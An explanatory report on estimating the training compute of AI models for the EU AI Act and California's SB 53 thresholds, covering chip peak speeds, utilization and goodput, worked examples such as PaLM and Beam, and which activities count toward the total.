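An Ironwood pod has up to 9,216 chips, so a cluster would need three full pods to pass the limit in FP8 and five in BF16. The word "maximum" suggests that the FP8 figure applies, since Ironwood can train in that format. The export rules are clearer because they state that the highest rating counts.

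For Ironwood, the condition on network speed (over 100 gigabits per second in the order, over 300 in Commerce's draft rule) could matter just as much. Chips in different pods communicate over the data center network, and Google Cloud lists its bandwidth as 100 gigabits per second per chip. Linked pods would exceed neither threshold if speed is measured per chip, but they would exceed both if it is measured per machine, because Google groups four chips into each machine, for a total of 400 gigabits per second.

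A single TPU 8t pod passes the limit in FP4, at 1.21 × 10^20 operations per second, so the links between pods no longer matter. If the usual pattern holds, the pod's BF16 speed would be a quarter of that, about 3 × 10^19, which is less than a third of the limit.

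## How much of a chip's peak speed a training run uses

Utilization, U, is the last input in the hardware-based formula. A chip's peak speed usually comes from a public document, but utilization depends on the model, the software, the network and how often machines fail. Published figures for training range from under 10% to nearly 70%, partly because people use the same term for different measurements.

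### Model utilization, hardware utilization and goodput

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires, while hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) also counts recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and have the chip recalculate them. If the chip repeats the whole forward pass, it performs eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so HFU is a third higher than MFU. Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* uses this ratio to convert older results for Nvidia chips to MFU, multiplying them by 0.75. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers don't have to count recomputation, so MFU is the better starting point for a European estimate.

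Goodput is the share of wall-clock time that a run spends on training steps that contribute to the final model. If a machine fails 20 minutes after the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's state), the developer restarts from the checkpoint and loses those 20 minutes of work plus the time the restart takes. Google's engineers also count lost work as unproductive when they measure the company's own TPUs, according to *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025).

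Because U is an average over the whole time the chips are in use, a developer has to adjust an MFU that covers only the time when training is running:

U = MFU × goodput

A run with 40% MFU and 80% goodput therefore has a U of 32%.

The guidelines call U "GPU utilisation", but monitoring software uses almost the same name for the share of time a chip is busy, so it is easy to enter the wrong figure. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that this share can stay high while MFU drops, because a chip waiting for data from memory still counts as busy. Even a figure labeled MFU may leave out idle time. For TPUs, the benchmarking tool in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) divides the model's operations by only the time the chips spent performing them. Multiplying that result by all the hours in a run would overstate the compute.

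The utilization figure may also be relative to the peak speed of a format other than the one used in training, as with Google's INT8 run. For example, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures 4-bit training against the 16-bit peak.

### What lowers utilization

Some of the shortfall arises because many chips can't reach their published peak even in tests that only multiply matrices. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, H100s averaged 56% of their published 16-bit peak but 70% of the highest speed they can reach in such a test.

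Memory speed also limits utilization. Chips can multiply numbers much faster than they can fetch them, so they need to use each number many times before fetching the next. Small models often don't provide enough arithmetic for this. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports results for five sizes of Romanian language model on the same four H100s. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, reached 12% MFU, while those with 560 million to 3.2 billion reached about 48% to 52%. Utilization fell at 6 billion.

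Chips that train a model together also have to exchange results at every step. The more chips share a batch of tokens, the less arithmetic each one does between exchanges. How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 8,960 TPU v5p chips with a batch of about 4 million tokens, or 468 tokens per chip. If the software divides only the tokens among the chips, each chip needs at least 850 to avoid waiting for the network. If it also divides the model's matrices, the minimum falls to 113, so 468 is enough to keep the chips calculating.

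Some developers use a pipeline, in which each group of chips handles different layers of the model. The later groups are idle until the first results reach them, and the earlier groups are idle while the last results pass through the rest of the pipeline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts this idle time at roughly 15% to 25% with four groups.

Failures matter more as a run gets larger, because most training stops when any one machine does. A full TPU v4 pod has 1,024 host computers, each controlling four chips. Jouppi and colleagues (2023) consider hosts that are unavailable between 0.1% and 1% of the time. If hosts fail independently, all 1,024 would be working at once about 36% of the time at 0.1% unavailability, and almost never at 1%. Optical switches in Google's pods can connect the working racks and leave out the others.

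Even with spare machines, a failure takes time to fix. *AXLearn* (2025), a paper on Apple's training software, describes a failure during a job on 32,768 TPUs. Apple lost 21 minutes of training: 4 to swap in spare chips, 9 to restore the checkpoint and the rest to repeat lost work.

Erben and colleagues consider the effect of failures on compute estimates minimal. They cite an estimate that failures every three hours reduced MFU by only 1% when Meta trained Llama 3. That works out to less than two minutes per failure, which seems very low compared with Apple's 21 minutes.

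### PaLM, a worked example from 2022

Google's PaLM is old but still a useful test because Google published enough about this large TPU run to compare the methods. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) reports that the 540-billion-parameter model was trained on 6,144 TPU v4 chips in two pods, with a hardware utilization of 57.8%. Google's benchmarking paper gives PaLM's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) as 46%.

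The running time comes from a passage in the PaLM paper that Heim quotes in an online discussion. Google used 6,144 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for 336 hours, "including some downtime and repeated steps". That is 8.4 million chip-hours, or 3.03 × 10^10 chip-seconds. With TPU v4's peak of 275 trillion FLOP/s, the possible totals are:

| Method | Total |
|---|---|
| Peak speed the whole time | 8.3 × 10^24 |
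| Peak × 57.8% hardware utilization | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Peak × 46% model utilization | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| 6 · P · D | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last row assumes about 780 billion training tokens and matches the total that Heim gives for PaLM.

Recomputation explains the difference between the second and third rows. HFU is about 1.26 times MFU, so the chips repeated roughly three-quarters of the forward pass.

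The third and fourth rows differ mainly because training was not always making progress. The 2.5 × 10^24 operations are 30% of what the chips could have performed at peak speed in those hours. If the chips ran at 46% MFU whenever training was making progress, it was making progress about two-thirds of the time. Downtime and repeated steps would account for the other third, although Google did not publish how much time went to each.

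Jouppi and colleagues write that PaLM sustained 57.8% of peak over 50 days, but this figure more likely describes the speed while training was running normally than a long-term average. The 50 days equal the 1,200 hours of training on 6,144 chips. At the matching MFU of 46%, that period alone would have produced 3.4 × 10^24 operations, a third more than the model needed. Repeated steps could explain some of the excess.

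PaLM would be below the European threshold even if its chips had run at peak speed throughout training. For a run three times as large, 6 · P · D would give 7.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, but the MFU calculation would give 1.15 × 10^25, which is above it.

### Beam, a recent run with published downtime

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives the figure that is missing for PaLM. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs over 21.9 days, mainly in BF16. MFU was 21% during steady training and averaged 18% including slow periods after restarts. Goodput was 77%.

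Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so 6 · P · D gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With Reflection's peak figure of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, the hardware-based formula gives very different totals depending on U:

| Utilization in the formula | Total |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the Commission's example | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 30%, the usual rule of thumb | 7.8 × 10^24 |
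| 21%, steady MFU | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| 18%, average MFU | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| 13.9%, average MFU × goodput | 3.6 × 10^24 |

Only the last total is close to the architecture-based estimate, at about 8% above it. An outsider who assumed that the run used 50% of the chips' peak speed would get a total almost four times too high, which would put Beam's pretraining above the European threshold. The total based on steady MFU, the figure an engineering team might quote first, is also outside the 30% margin in the Commission's guidelines.

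The cluster spent 1.7 of the 21.9 days on other work. Training also had to recover from interruptions 103 times, or about once every five hours. Restarting typically took 10 minutes, and returning to 95% of normal speed took another 50. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before it was back to full speed. Reflection counts the slow recovery toward average MFU and the stoppage toward goodput, so a calculation needs both figures.

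Goodput also rose during the run, from 73% over the first four-fifths of the steps to 92% over the last fifth, after Reflection relaunched the job with a set of fixes. Measuring utilization only on a few good days near the end would therefore have given a misleading average.

Counting spare chips can cause a different error. Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for the main job and kept the other eight as spares, which ran less important work. Someone who counted racks and multiplied by 72 would overstate the number of chips on the main job by 12.5%.

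### Published figures for TPUs, Trainium and GPUs

AXLearn has the most useful comparison of chips because Apple trained the same models on several types. The table's ranges for Llama 2 and Qwen3 cover different training software on identical hardware. For Apple's own models, the higher figure is for the smaller number of chips. AXLearn does not state a number format, but its speeds for the Llama 2 models fit the chips' 16-bit peaks.

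| Model | Chips | Format | MFU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 256 TPU v5p | 16-bit (inferred) | 47–66% | *AXLearn* |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 256 H100 | 16-bit (inferred) | 30–55% | *AXLearn* |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 1,024 Trainium2 | 16-bit (inferred) | 24% | *AXLearn* |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 512 TPU v5p | 16-bit (inferred) | 64–68% | *AXLearn* |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 512 H100 | 16-bit (inferred) | 35–47% | *AXLearn* |
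| Llama 2, 70 billion | 1,024 Trainium2 | 16-bit (inferred) | 25% | *AXLearn* |
| Qwen3, 30 billion (3 billion active) | 512 TPU v5p | Not stated | 31–32% | *AXLearn* |
| Qwen3, 30 billion (3 billion active) | 512 Nvidia B200 | Not stated | 19–20% | *AXLearn* |
| Apple model, 70 billion | 256 to 4,096 TPUs | Not stated | 63–52% | *AXLearn* |
| Apple model, 150 billion | 8,192 to 32,768 TPUs | Not stated | 41–38% | *AXLearn* |
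| Beam, 501 billion (23 billion active) | 6,144 GB300 | Mainly BF16 | 18–21% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% of peak speed as the typical range for language models, citing a 2022 publication that is older than most of the chips in the table. The range still covers most of these results, but dense models on TPU v5p can exceed it, and mixture-of-experts models on Nvidia's newest chips are at or below its lower end. In a later training stage on longer texts, Beam reached only 13.7% at 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000.

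The 50% in the Commission's example is reasonable for a dense model on a few hundred well-tuned chips. It is too high for every run in the table that used more than 5,000 chips, even before subtracting downtime. Epoch AI's 2022 guide recommended 30% for language models. That is a safer default, but it would still more than double the estimate for Beam.

The figures also differ in which operations they count. In Apple's test of the Qwen3 model, 512 TPU v5p chips processed 1.3 million tokens per second. At six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 10% of the chips' combined peak, but AXLearn gives 32%, probably because it also counts attention. The batch size and step time imply texts of about 16,000 tokens, long enough for attention to account for most of the operations in a model with so few active parameters.

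Reflection excludes the uncounted part of attention from its MFU. It estimates that this part makes up only about 2% of the operations in pretraining, but the share is probably much larger for texts of 512,000 tokens, so the 7.7% understates how much arithmetic the chips did. A developer who calculates compute from a source's MFU and compares the result with 6 · P · D should first check whether both treat attention the same way.

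### Why one developer's figure may not fit another's

The table shows that the share of peak speed a training run uses depends heavily on software. Apple's slowest and fastest results for the smaller Llama 2 model on H100s differ by a factor of 1.8. The best software also varies with the model. MaxText was faster than Nvidia's Megatron-LM on the 7-billion-parameter version but slower on the 70-billion-parameter one. Reflection cut the time for each training step by 10% by replacing a single routine that had been interfering with communication between chips.

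The Trainium2 results are hard to generalize because Apple tested only its own software on that chip. AXLearn notes that reaching a chip's best performance takes specialized code and expertise for each type of hardware. A developer that uses Trainium as its main training chip has a strong reason to write such code, so its utilization could be much higher than 25%.

A GPU's utilization is also a poor substitute for a TPU's. On the larger Llama 2 model, TPU v5p reached up to 68% of its peak speed and the H100 up to 47%. The H100 was still faster, at about 467 trillion FLOP/s against 312 trillion, because its peak is more than twice as high. Multiplying the H100's peak by the TPU's utilization would overstate the H100's speed by 44%.

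Public TPU benchmarks are closer to what Google might achieve, but they tend to be run under favorable conditions. In Google's TPU v4 tests, language models reached 44% to 56% MFU on up to 2,048 chips. Google used synthetic data and stopped before training finished, so the results don't include the interruptions of a run that lasts months. Apple's results suggest that utilization would also fall on a larger cluster, even with the same software.

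Google can speed up a training run by rearranging the connections between TPU v4 chips to suit the model. Jouppi and colleagues report speedups of 1.2 to 2.3 times from changing the arrangement together with other settings. An outsider who knows the chip and the model would still not know which arrangement Google chose.

### Why generating text uses less of the peak

During training, a model processes all the tokens of a text at once. When it generates text, it produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read the active parameters from memory for each token.

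Suppose an H100 generates a single text with a dense model in 16-bit numbers. Each parameter takes two bytes and needs two operations per token, so the chip performs one operation for every byte it reads. It can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, which limits it to about 3.35 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of its peak. Generating many texts together helps because the chip can use each parameter for all of them before fetching the next. However, each text also has its own stored data, which takes up memory and must also be read.

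Measurements in *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) fit this explanation. On one H100, two small audio-language models used 0.1% and 0.3% of the chip's peak speed when they handled requests one at a time, and about 10% when they handled many together. A large developer with better-tuned systems may exceed 10%, but these results give no reason to assume it would reach the utilization of ordinary training.

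In reinforcement learning, the difference between peak and actual compute can be very large. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for roughly four weeks of reinforcement learning on Beam, with about four to five GPUs generating rollouts for every one that updated the model. At their 16-bit peak, the GPUs could have performed 5.7 × 10^25 operations in that time. Applying the 18% MFU from pretraining would give 1.0 × 10^25, enough to reach the European threshold before counting any pretraining.

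Counting tokens gives a much lower figure. Reflection reports more than 100 million rollouts. If they averaged 50,000 tokens and the company trained on all of them, this stage would have taken about 9 × 10^23 operations, counting eight per active parameter per token and leaving out attention. That is less than 2% of the peak. The average length is an assumption, but the 18% figure would require an average of about 550,000 tokens. A developer that records how many tokens it generates can calculate this stage's compute from that count and the model's architecture, without guessing the utilization.

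## Which computation belongs in the total

Once a developer knows how many operations its chips performed, it still has to decide which ones count toward the training total. It may also have used the same chips to test models, try out ideas and serve customers, and most of that work doesn't count. The European Commission's guidelines contain the most detailed official list of the computation that does.

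The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It gives examples instead of a complete list because training methods vary widely and change fast. This broad total applies to the 10^25 threshold. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission uses a narrower total that includes only work contributing directly to parameter updates. A model trained on a lot of privately generated text can therefore have a higher total for the 10^25 test than for the 10^23 test.

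### What the Commission counts

Anything that directly updates the model's parameters counts, whether it happens in pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

The compute used to generate synthetic training data also counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. The Commission includes samples that the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those 10. The amount of compute depends on the size of the model that generates the data, which may be much larger than the model trained on it.

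Epoch AI's 2025 article *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the model's pretraining compute budget, which it calls a relatively extreme case. The data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published. A developer that buys data from another company's model may therefore have to guess how many operations it took to generate.

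Developers also build new models from existing ones, for example by averaging the parameters of two models or by using a finished model as the starting point for another. In both cases, the compute that trained the existing parameters counts toward the new model's total. If a provider starts from its own model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training, the new total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

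### What the Commission leaves out

| Activity | Reason in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | They only diagnose the model and don't improve it |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | They help only through what people learn from them |
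| Training the teacher model used in distillation | None |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | None |
| Recomputation to save memory | None |

The reason for excluding public synthetic data applies to a developer that collects text from the web and can't tell which pages a model wrote, but not to one that generates a data set and then publishes it. Although the second developer knows how much compute it used to generate the data, the exclusion as worded still covers that compute, so publishing the data could reduce the total.

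Discarded samples, which count toward the total, are also hard to separate from failed experiments, which don't. Suppose a developer generates ten equal batches of math problems, finds nine of them too easy and trains on the tenth. The generation compute that counts is ten times as large if the developer calls the nine batches discarded samples as it is if the developer calls them failed experiments.

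The exclusion for distillation covers only the teacher's training. Running the teacher to produce outputs for the student contributes to the student's capabilities, so it should count under the general rule. But training the teacher usually takes more computation than running it for this purpose. A teacher that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train could produce a student with a total of 9 × 10^24, below the European threshold. Epoch AI warns that totals like this can understate what distilled models can do, and gives the example of Meta's smaller Llama 4 models, which were distilled from a larger one.

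One practical reason to exclude the training of auxiliary models, according to Erben and colleagues, is that it is very difficult to work out how much that training improved the main model's training data. Counting all of a teacher model's training compute toward every student model that learns from it would also count the same operations several times.

The guidelines apply the exclusions for teachers and reward models "whether or not" the teacher or reward model "coincides with the concerned model". Taken literally, this wording would let a developer that uses a model as its own teacher leave out the compute used to train that model. That can't be right if the final model keeps the parameters from that training, because providers should also include under the guidelines any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

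### A two-question test

Erben and colleagues proposed a shorter rule. For any doubtful activity, the developer asks:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for training that depend on the model's current state?

If the answer to either question is yes, the computation counts.

The second question is meant to separate work for one model from work that other developers could reuse. Games that a model plays against itself count, because the positions depend on how well it plays at that point. Generating a synthetic set of math problems doesn't count, because the set could train a different model just as well. Erben and colleagues compare such a set to one written by people, and add that an auditor would struggle to tell which parts of a data set a model wrote.

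The Commission did not adopt their test, and they acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act supports counting this compute. The choice can decide whether a model is over the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If training takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP and generating private, reusable data takes another 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 8 × 10^24 under their test, which excludes the data generation, and 1.05 × 10^25 under the Commission's guidelines, which include it.

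Their test is less clear for distillation. They count a teacher model's "soft labels", its probabilities for each possible answer, as an input. But if the teacher labels a fixed set of texts, the labels don't depend on what the student model has learned so far, so the answer to the second question would be no.

They are also more lenient about some reused parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model built from ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, they would count only the largest single total, 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission's rule seems to give 10^26. They argue that the combined model mostly draws on abilities its parts already have, but they concede that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. For a model made by merging specialized versions of the same model, they would count the shared base once and add the compute used separately for each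 version.

### The 20% cut-off

Erben and colleagues would reduce paperwork by letting developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together take less than 20% of training compute. They chose 20% because it is slightly more than the typical gap between either standard estimate and the geometric mean of the two. A regulator could still require a developer to count a particular technique.

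For many activities, the cut-off makes no practical difference. For example, one stage of training the open model Tülu 405B on human preferences took an estimated 5 × 10^20 operations, out of a training total of about 4 × 10^25. Near a threshold, though, omitting 20% can matter. A developer with a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 operations could leave out 19% of it and arrive at 9.7 × 10^24, which is below a threshold of 10^25.

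The Commission did not adopt a cut-off. Its 30% margin allows for uncertainty in an estimate, but it does not let a provider leave out computation it knows about.

### Industry guidance and recomputation

In May 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published an *Issue Brief* with guidance on measuring training compute. The brief accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring the small normalization steps between layers. It also excludes the compute used for discarded versions of a model. It does not mention synthetic data, distillation or reward models.

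The Commission's guidelines exclude recomputation without giving a reason. The brief explains that the repeated operations save memory but don't make the model more capable. If recomputation counted, two developers could train identical models and get different totals because one had more memory. Counting a repeat of the whole forward pass would raise a total of 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP to 1.01 × 10^25.

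When a system contains several models, the Forum adds up their compute only if the developer trained them together. It treats a chat model and a separately trained safety filter as two models, even if users always encounter them as one product.

### The cost of reinforcement learning

Rollouts count under both the Commission's rule and the two-question test. They are synthetic data that a developer normally keeps private, though the Commission doesn't name them. They also depend on the model's current state, because the model being trained generates them.

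If the developer trains the model on every rollout, each token takes about 8 · P operations (2 · P to generate it and 6 · P to train on it), where P is the number of active parameters. If the developer trains on only one rollout in ten, it generates ten tokens for each one it uses. Each token used then requires about 26 · P operations (20 · P for generation and 6 · P for training).

Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and pretraining took 9 × 10^24 FLOP. It then learns from 1 trillion tokens of rollouts:

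| Rollouts used | Generation | Learning | Whole stage | Total with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^23 | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| One in ten | 2 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 1.16 × 10^25 |

Only the second model exceeds the European threshold, although both trained on the same number of tokens. A developer that counted the learning steps and ignored generation would get 9.6 × 10^24 for both models.

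The total in the second case could again be 9.8 × 10^24 under the guidance that Erben and colleagues drafted for developers. That guidance lets developers leave out computation whose outputs are never used to calculate parameter updates, which seems to describe discarded rollouts. The Commission's example of 100 samples supports the higher figure.

Scoring can also add a large amount of computation. If a reward model of the same size processes every rollout, it takes another 2 · P operations per generated token, which raises the total in the one-in-ten case from 26 · P to 46 · P per token used. The guidelines exclude the reward model's training but don't mention its use, so scoring probably counts under the general rule. A simple program that checks a math answer takes almost no computation by comparison.

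### What developers have disclosed about its share

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Later models devote more to the other stages, but most of the available figures are outsiders' estimates:

- **Llama 3.1 405B:** Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning took about 1% as much compute as pretraining.
- **OpenAI's o1:** Epoch AI puts the compute for reasoning training at probably less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining, assuming that o1 was built on GPT-4o.
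- **DeepSeek's R1 models:** Erben and colleagues attribute about 20% of R1's compute budget to the stages after pretraining. Epoch AI gives reinforcement learning for the related R1-Zero as one-fifth of *pretraining* compute, which is about 17% of the two combined.
- **Reflection's Beam:** The rough estimate in the previous section, 9 × 10^23 operations, would be about 21% of the total with pretraining. It depends on an assumed average rollout length.

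In 2025, Epoch AI wrote that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. Growth that fast can't last long, because two tenfold increases would take reasoning training from 10% of pretraining compute to ten times pretraining compute in less than a year.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports a later clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. The disclosures don't give that work's share of the total. The post doesn't mention synthetic data, which could add to the total under European rules.

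Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record on pretraining loss, a measure of prediction error. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Pretraining loss therefore can't show how much compute that stage took.

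### What SB 53 settles

California's SB 53 counts the original training run and later training toward one total. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, had a separate test for fine-tuned models. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would also have been covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

Rollouts probably count in California, because the law mentions reinforcement learning without limiting it to the learning steps. It is much less clear whether the total includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data and discarded samples, or to train teachers and reward models, so developers have to decide for themselves.

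Recomputation is especially hard to classify under SB 53. The statute refers to the quantity of computing power used for training, which on a literal reading includes repeated operations. On that reading, a model that needs 8 × 10^25 operations becomes a frontier model if the chips repeat every forward pass, because the total rises to 1.07 × 10^26. Both the industry's guidance and the Commission's exclude recomputation, and a developer could cite them, but the statute adopts neither.

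The table compares the four approaches. "Open" means that the text doesn't settle the point.

| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts used for learning | Count | Count | Open | Probably count |
| Discarded rollouts | Count | Probably don't count | Open | Open |
| Private, reusable synthetic data | Counts | Doesn't count | Open | Open |
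| Training a separate, fixed teacher or reward model | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Open | Open |
| Recomputation | Doesn't count | Open | Doesn't count | Open, but the wording suggests it counts |
| Discarded experiments | Don't count | Don't count | Don't count | Open |
| The developer's own base model | Counts | Counts | Open | Counts |

### Why chip records can't settle the total

A chip performs the same kinds of operation in an evaluation as in a rollout. Suppose a developer's TPUs perform 1.3 × 10^25 operations: 8 × 10^24 for pretraining, 1.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, 1 × 10^24 for evaluations and 2.5 × 10^24 for experiments that it later abandons. The European total includes only pretraining and reinforcement learning, so it is 9.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Someone who saw only the chip records would count all 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is above it.

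Developers could run counted and uncounted work on separate chips, but Erben and colleagues warn that this may slow communication between the chips. They therefore advise regulators not to exclude specific techniques. Their own exclusion of reusable synthetic data creates the same difficulty of separating counted from uncounted work, as do several items on the Commission's list.

More detailed logs would help a regulator decide which computation to count. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company record every workload in a database, with its type, the chip it ran on and the number of chip-hours. Their example covers Nvidia GPUs, Google's seventh-generation TPU and Trainium2, and lists the model and data involved. The workload types are broad because the proposal is meant to check whether companies are slowing their research on AI capabilities.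 An entry marked "R&D" could be a final training run or an abandoned experiment, and a regulator would need the model and data details to tell which.

Developers can already sort some of their work by purpose. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) lists compute allocation among the figures the company wants the public to see. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute during one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That category doesn't match the legal ones, because safety work can include both evaluations, which don't count in Europe, and safety training, which does.

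The purpose of a computation can also change after it has finished. The Commission excludes only "purely diagnostic" work. If a developer tests a model on programming tasks and later trains on the best solutions, the test produced training data and should arguably count, even if it was logged as an evaluation.

When a new version of a model reuses a base model, its total includes the earlier training, which may have happened long before and on other chips. Suppose pretraining took 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP on TPU v5p, and two successive updates on Ironwood took 9 × 10^23 each. The second update brings the total to 1.03 × 10^25, just above the European threshold of 10^25, but a developer who checked only the records for that update would count less than a tenth of the threshold.

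If the two updates are instead separate versions of the same base, one for programming and one for conversation, each version totals 9.4 × 10^24. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as part of the same model, which suggests adding both updates to the base. But the programming work doesn't add to the conversational version's capabilities, so the general rule suggests counting them separately. The guidelines include no rule for choosing between these approaches. The Frontier Model Forum would require developers to report only the best version of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months, and only if several versions each exceed the threshold. In this example, neither version exceeds the threshold.

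## Deciding whether a run crosses a threshold: a worked example

The training run in this section is invented. A developer trains a language model on 16,384 of Google's Ironwood chips for 60 days. The chips fill most of two pods, since Google Cloud lists 9,216 per pod. The developer trains in BF16, and each chip's peak in that format is 2,307 trillion FLOP/s. Utilization, not counting recomputation, averages 40% over all 60 days, including interruptions.

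The hardware-based formula gives:

16,384 × (60 × 86,400) × (2.307 × 10^15) × 0.4 ≈ 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The architecture-based formula would give the same total for a model with 400 billion active parameters trained on about 33 trillion tokens. The run's total is almost eight times the European threshold of 10^25 and 22% below the Californian threshold of 10^26.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the table changes one thing and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

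| Change | Total | SB 53 (10^26) | EU AI Act (10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 × 10^25 | Below | Above |
| Utilization of 30% | 5.9 × 10^25 | Below | Above |
| Utilization of 50% | 9.8 × 10^25 | Below | Above |
| 80 days instead of 60 | 1.05 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| Reinforcement learning worth 30% of the base run | 1.02 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| Mistake: 40% applied to the FP8 peak | 1.6 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
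| Mistake: each chip counted as two devices | 1.6 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

The formula multiplies its inputs, so the run would reach 10^26 if any one of them were 28% higher, at about 20,900 chips, 77 days or 51% utilization. The run would stay below the European threshold only if the chips averaged about 5% of their peak or less, which would be very low even for a badly run pretraining job.

The FP8 row is wrong only because the developer measured the 40% against the BF16 peak. Training in FP8 would not necessarily change the total. If it made training 1.4 times as fast, the developer would process the same 33 trillion tokens in 43 days, and the total would still be 7.8 × 10^25. The total would rise to 1.1 × 10^26 only if the developer ran the chips for the full 60 days and trained on more data.

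The table includes a row for reinforcement learning because SB 53 explicitly counts that stage. The total is only 2% above the threshold. If utilization were 39% instead of 40%, the total would be 9.9 × 10^25, and the model would not be a frontier model. Few developers could defend a utilization figure to the nearest percentage point before a run, and some would struggle to do so afterwards.

### The European margin of 30%

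The European Commission accepts an estimate if the provider's best judgment is that it is accurate to within 30%. The margin is a percentage of the reported estimate. For the example, it runs from 5.5 × 10^25 to 1.02 × 10^26, and all of that range is above 10^25. (A margin of 30% of the true total would give a slightly different range, from 6.0 × 10^25 to 1.12 × 10^26.)

A developer that knows only that its utilization will be between 30% and 50% already has an uncertainty of 25% either way, which leaves little of the margin for errors in the number of chips, the length of the run or the compute used for reinforcement learning. The Commission also expects providers to document their assumptions and the resulting uncertainty.

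The margin matters more for a shorter run. If the developer used the same chips for only seven days, its estimate would be 9.1 × 10^24, with a range from 6.4 × 10^24 to 1.19 × 10^25. Under the guidelines, the provider acts on the estimate itself, which is below the threshold, so it doesn't have to notify the Commission yet. It should still watch its actual and expected compute closely.

Article 51(2) refers to the computation used, so the margin does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. If the seven-day run took 1.1 × 10^25 operations, the model has met the threshold, whatever the provider estimated. A provider that discovers this months later could already have missed the notification deadline. The Commission can then designate the model as having systemic risk and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

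The uncertainties in the 60-day run would start to matter in Europe if the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26. Erben and colleagues recommended this increase in 2025 because they thought 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

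### When the range straddles the Californian threshold

SB 53 doesn't provide a margin of error. If the developer applies the European 30% margin to its estimate, the top of the range is just above 10^26, so the developer can't rule out that the model is covered.

It makes sense to narrow the range first. Utilization is a forecast before training, but after the run the developer has records of how many tokens the model processed and how long each step took. The developer can calculate the total from the token count and the model's architecture, without relying on utilization. If the result is 7.9 × 10^25, the two estimates support each other and the model is probably below the threshold.

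Better measurement won't settle what the law counts. If the chips repeated the whole forward pass to save memory, and a court decided that recomputation counts, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26. The same legal question applies to compute used to generate private synthetic data. A developer in this position can get legal advice or write down its reasoning.

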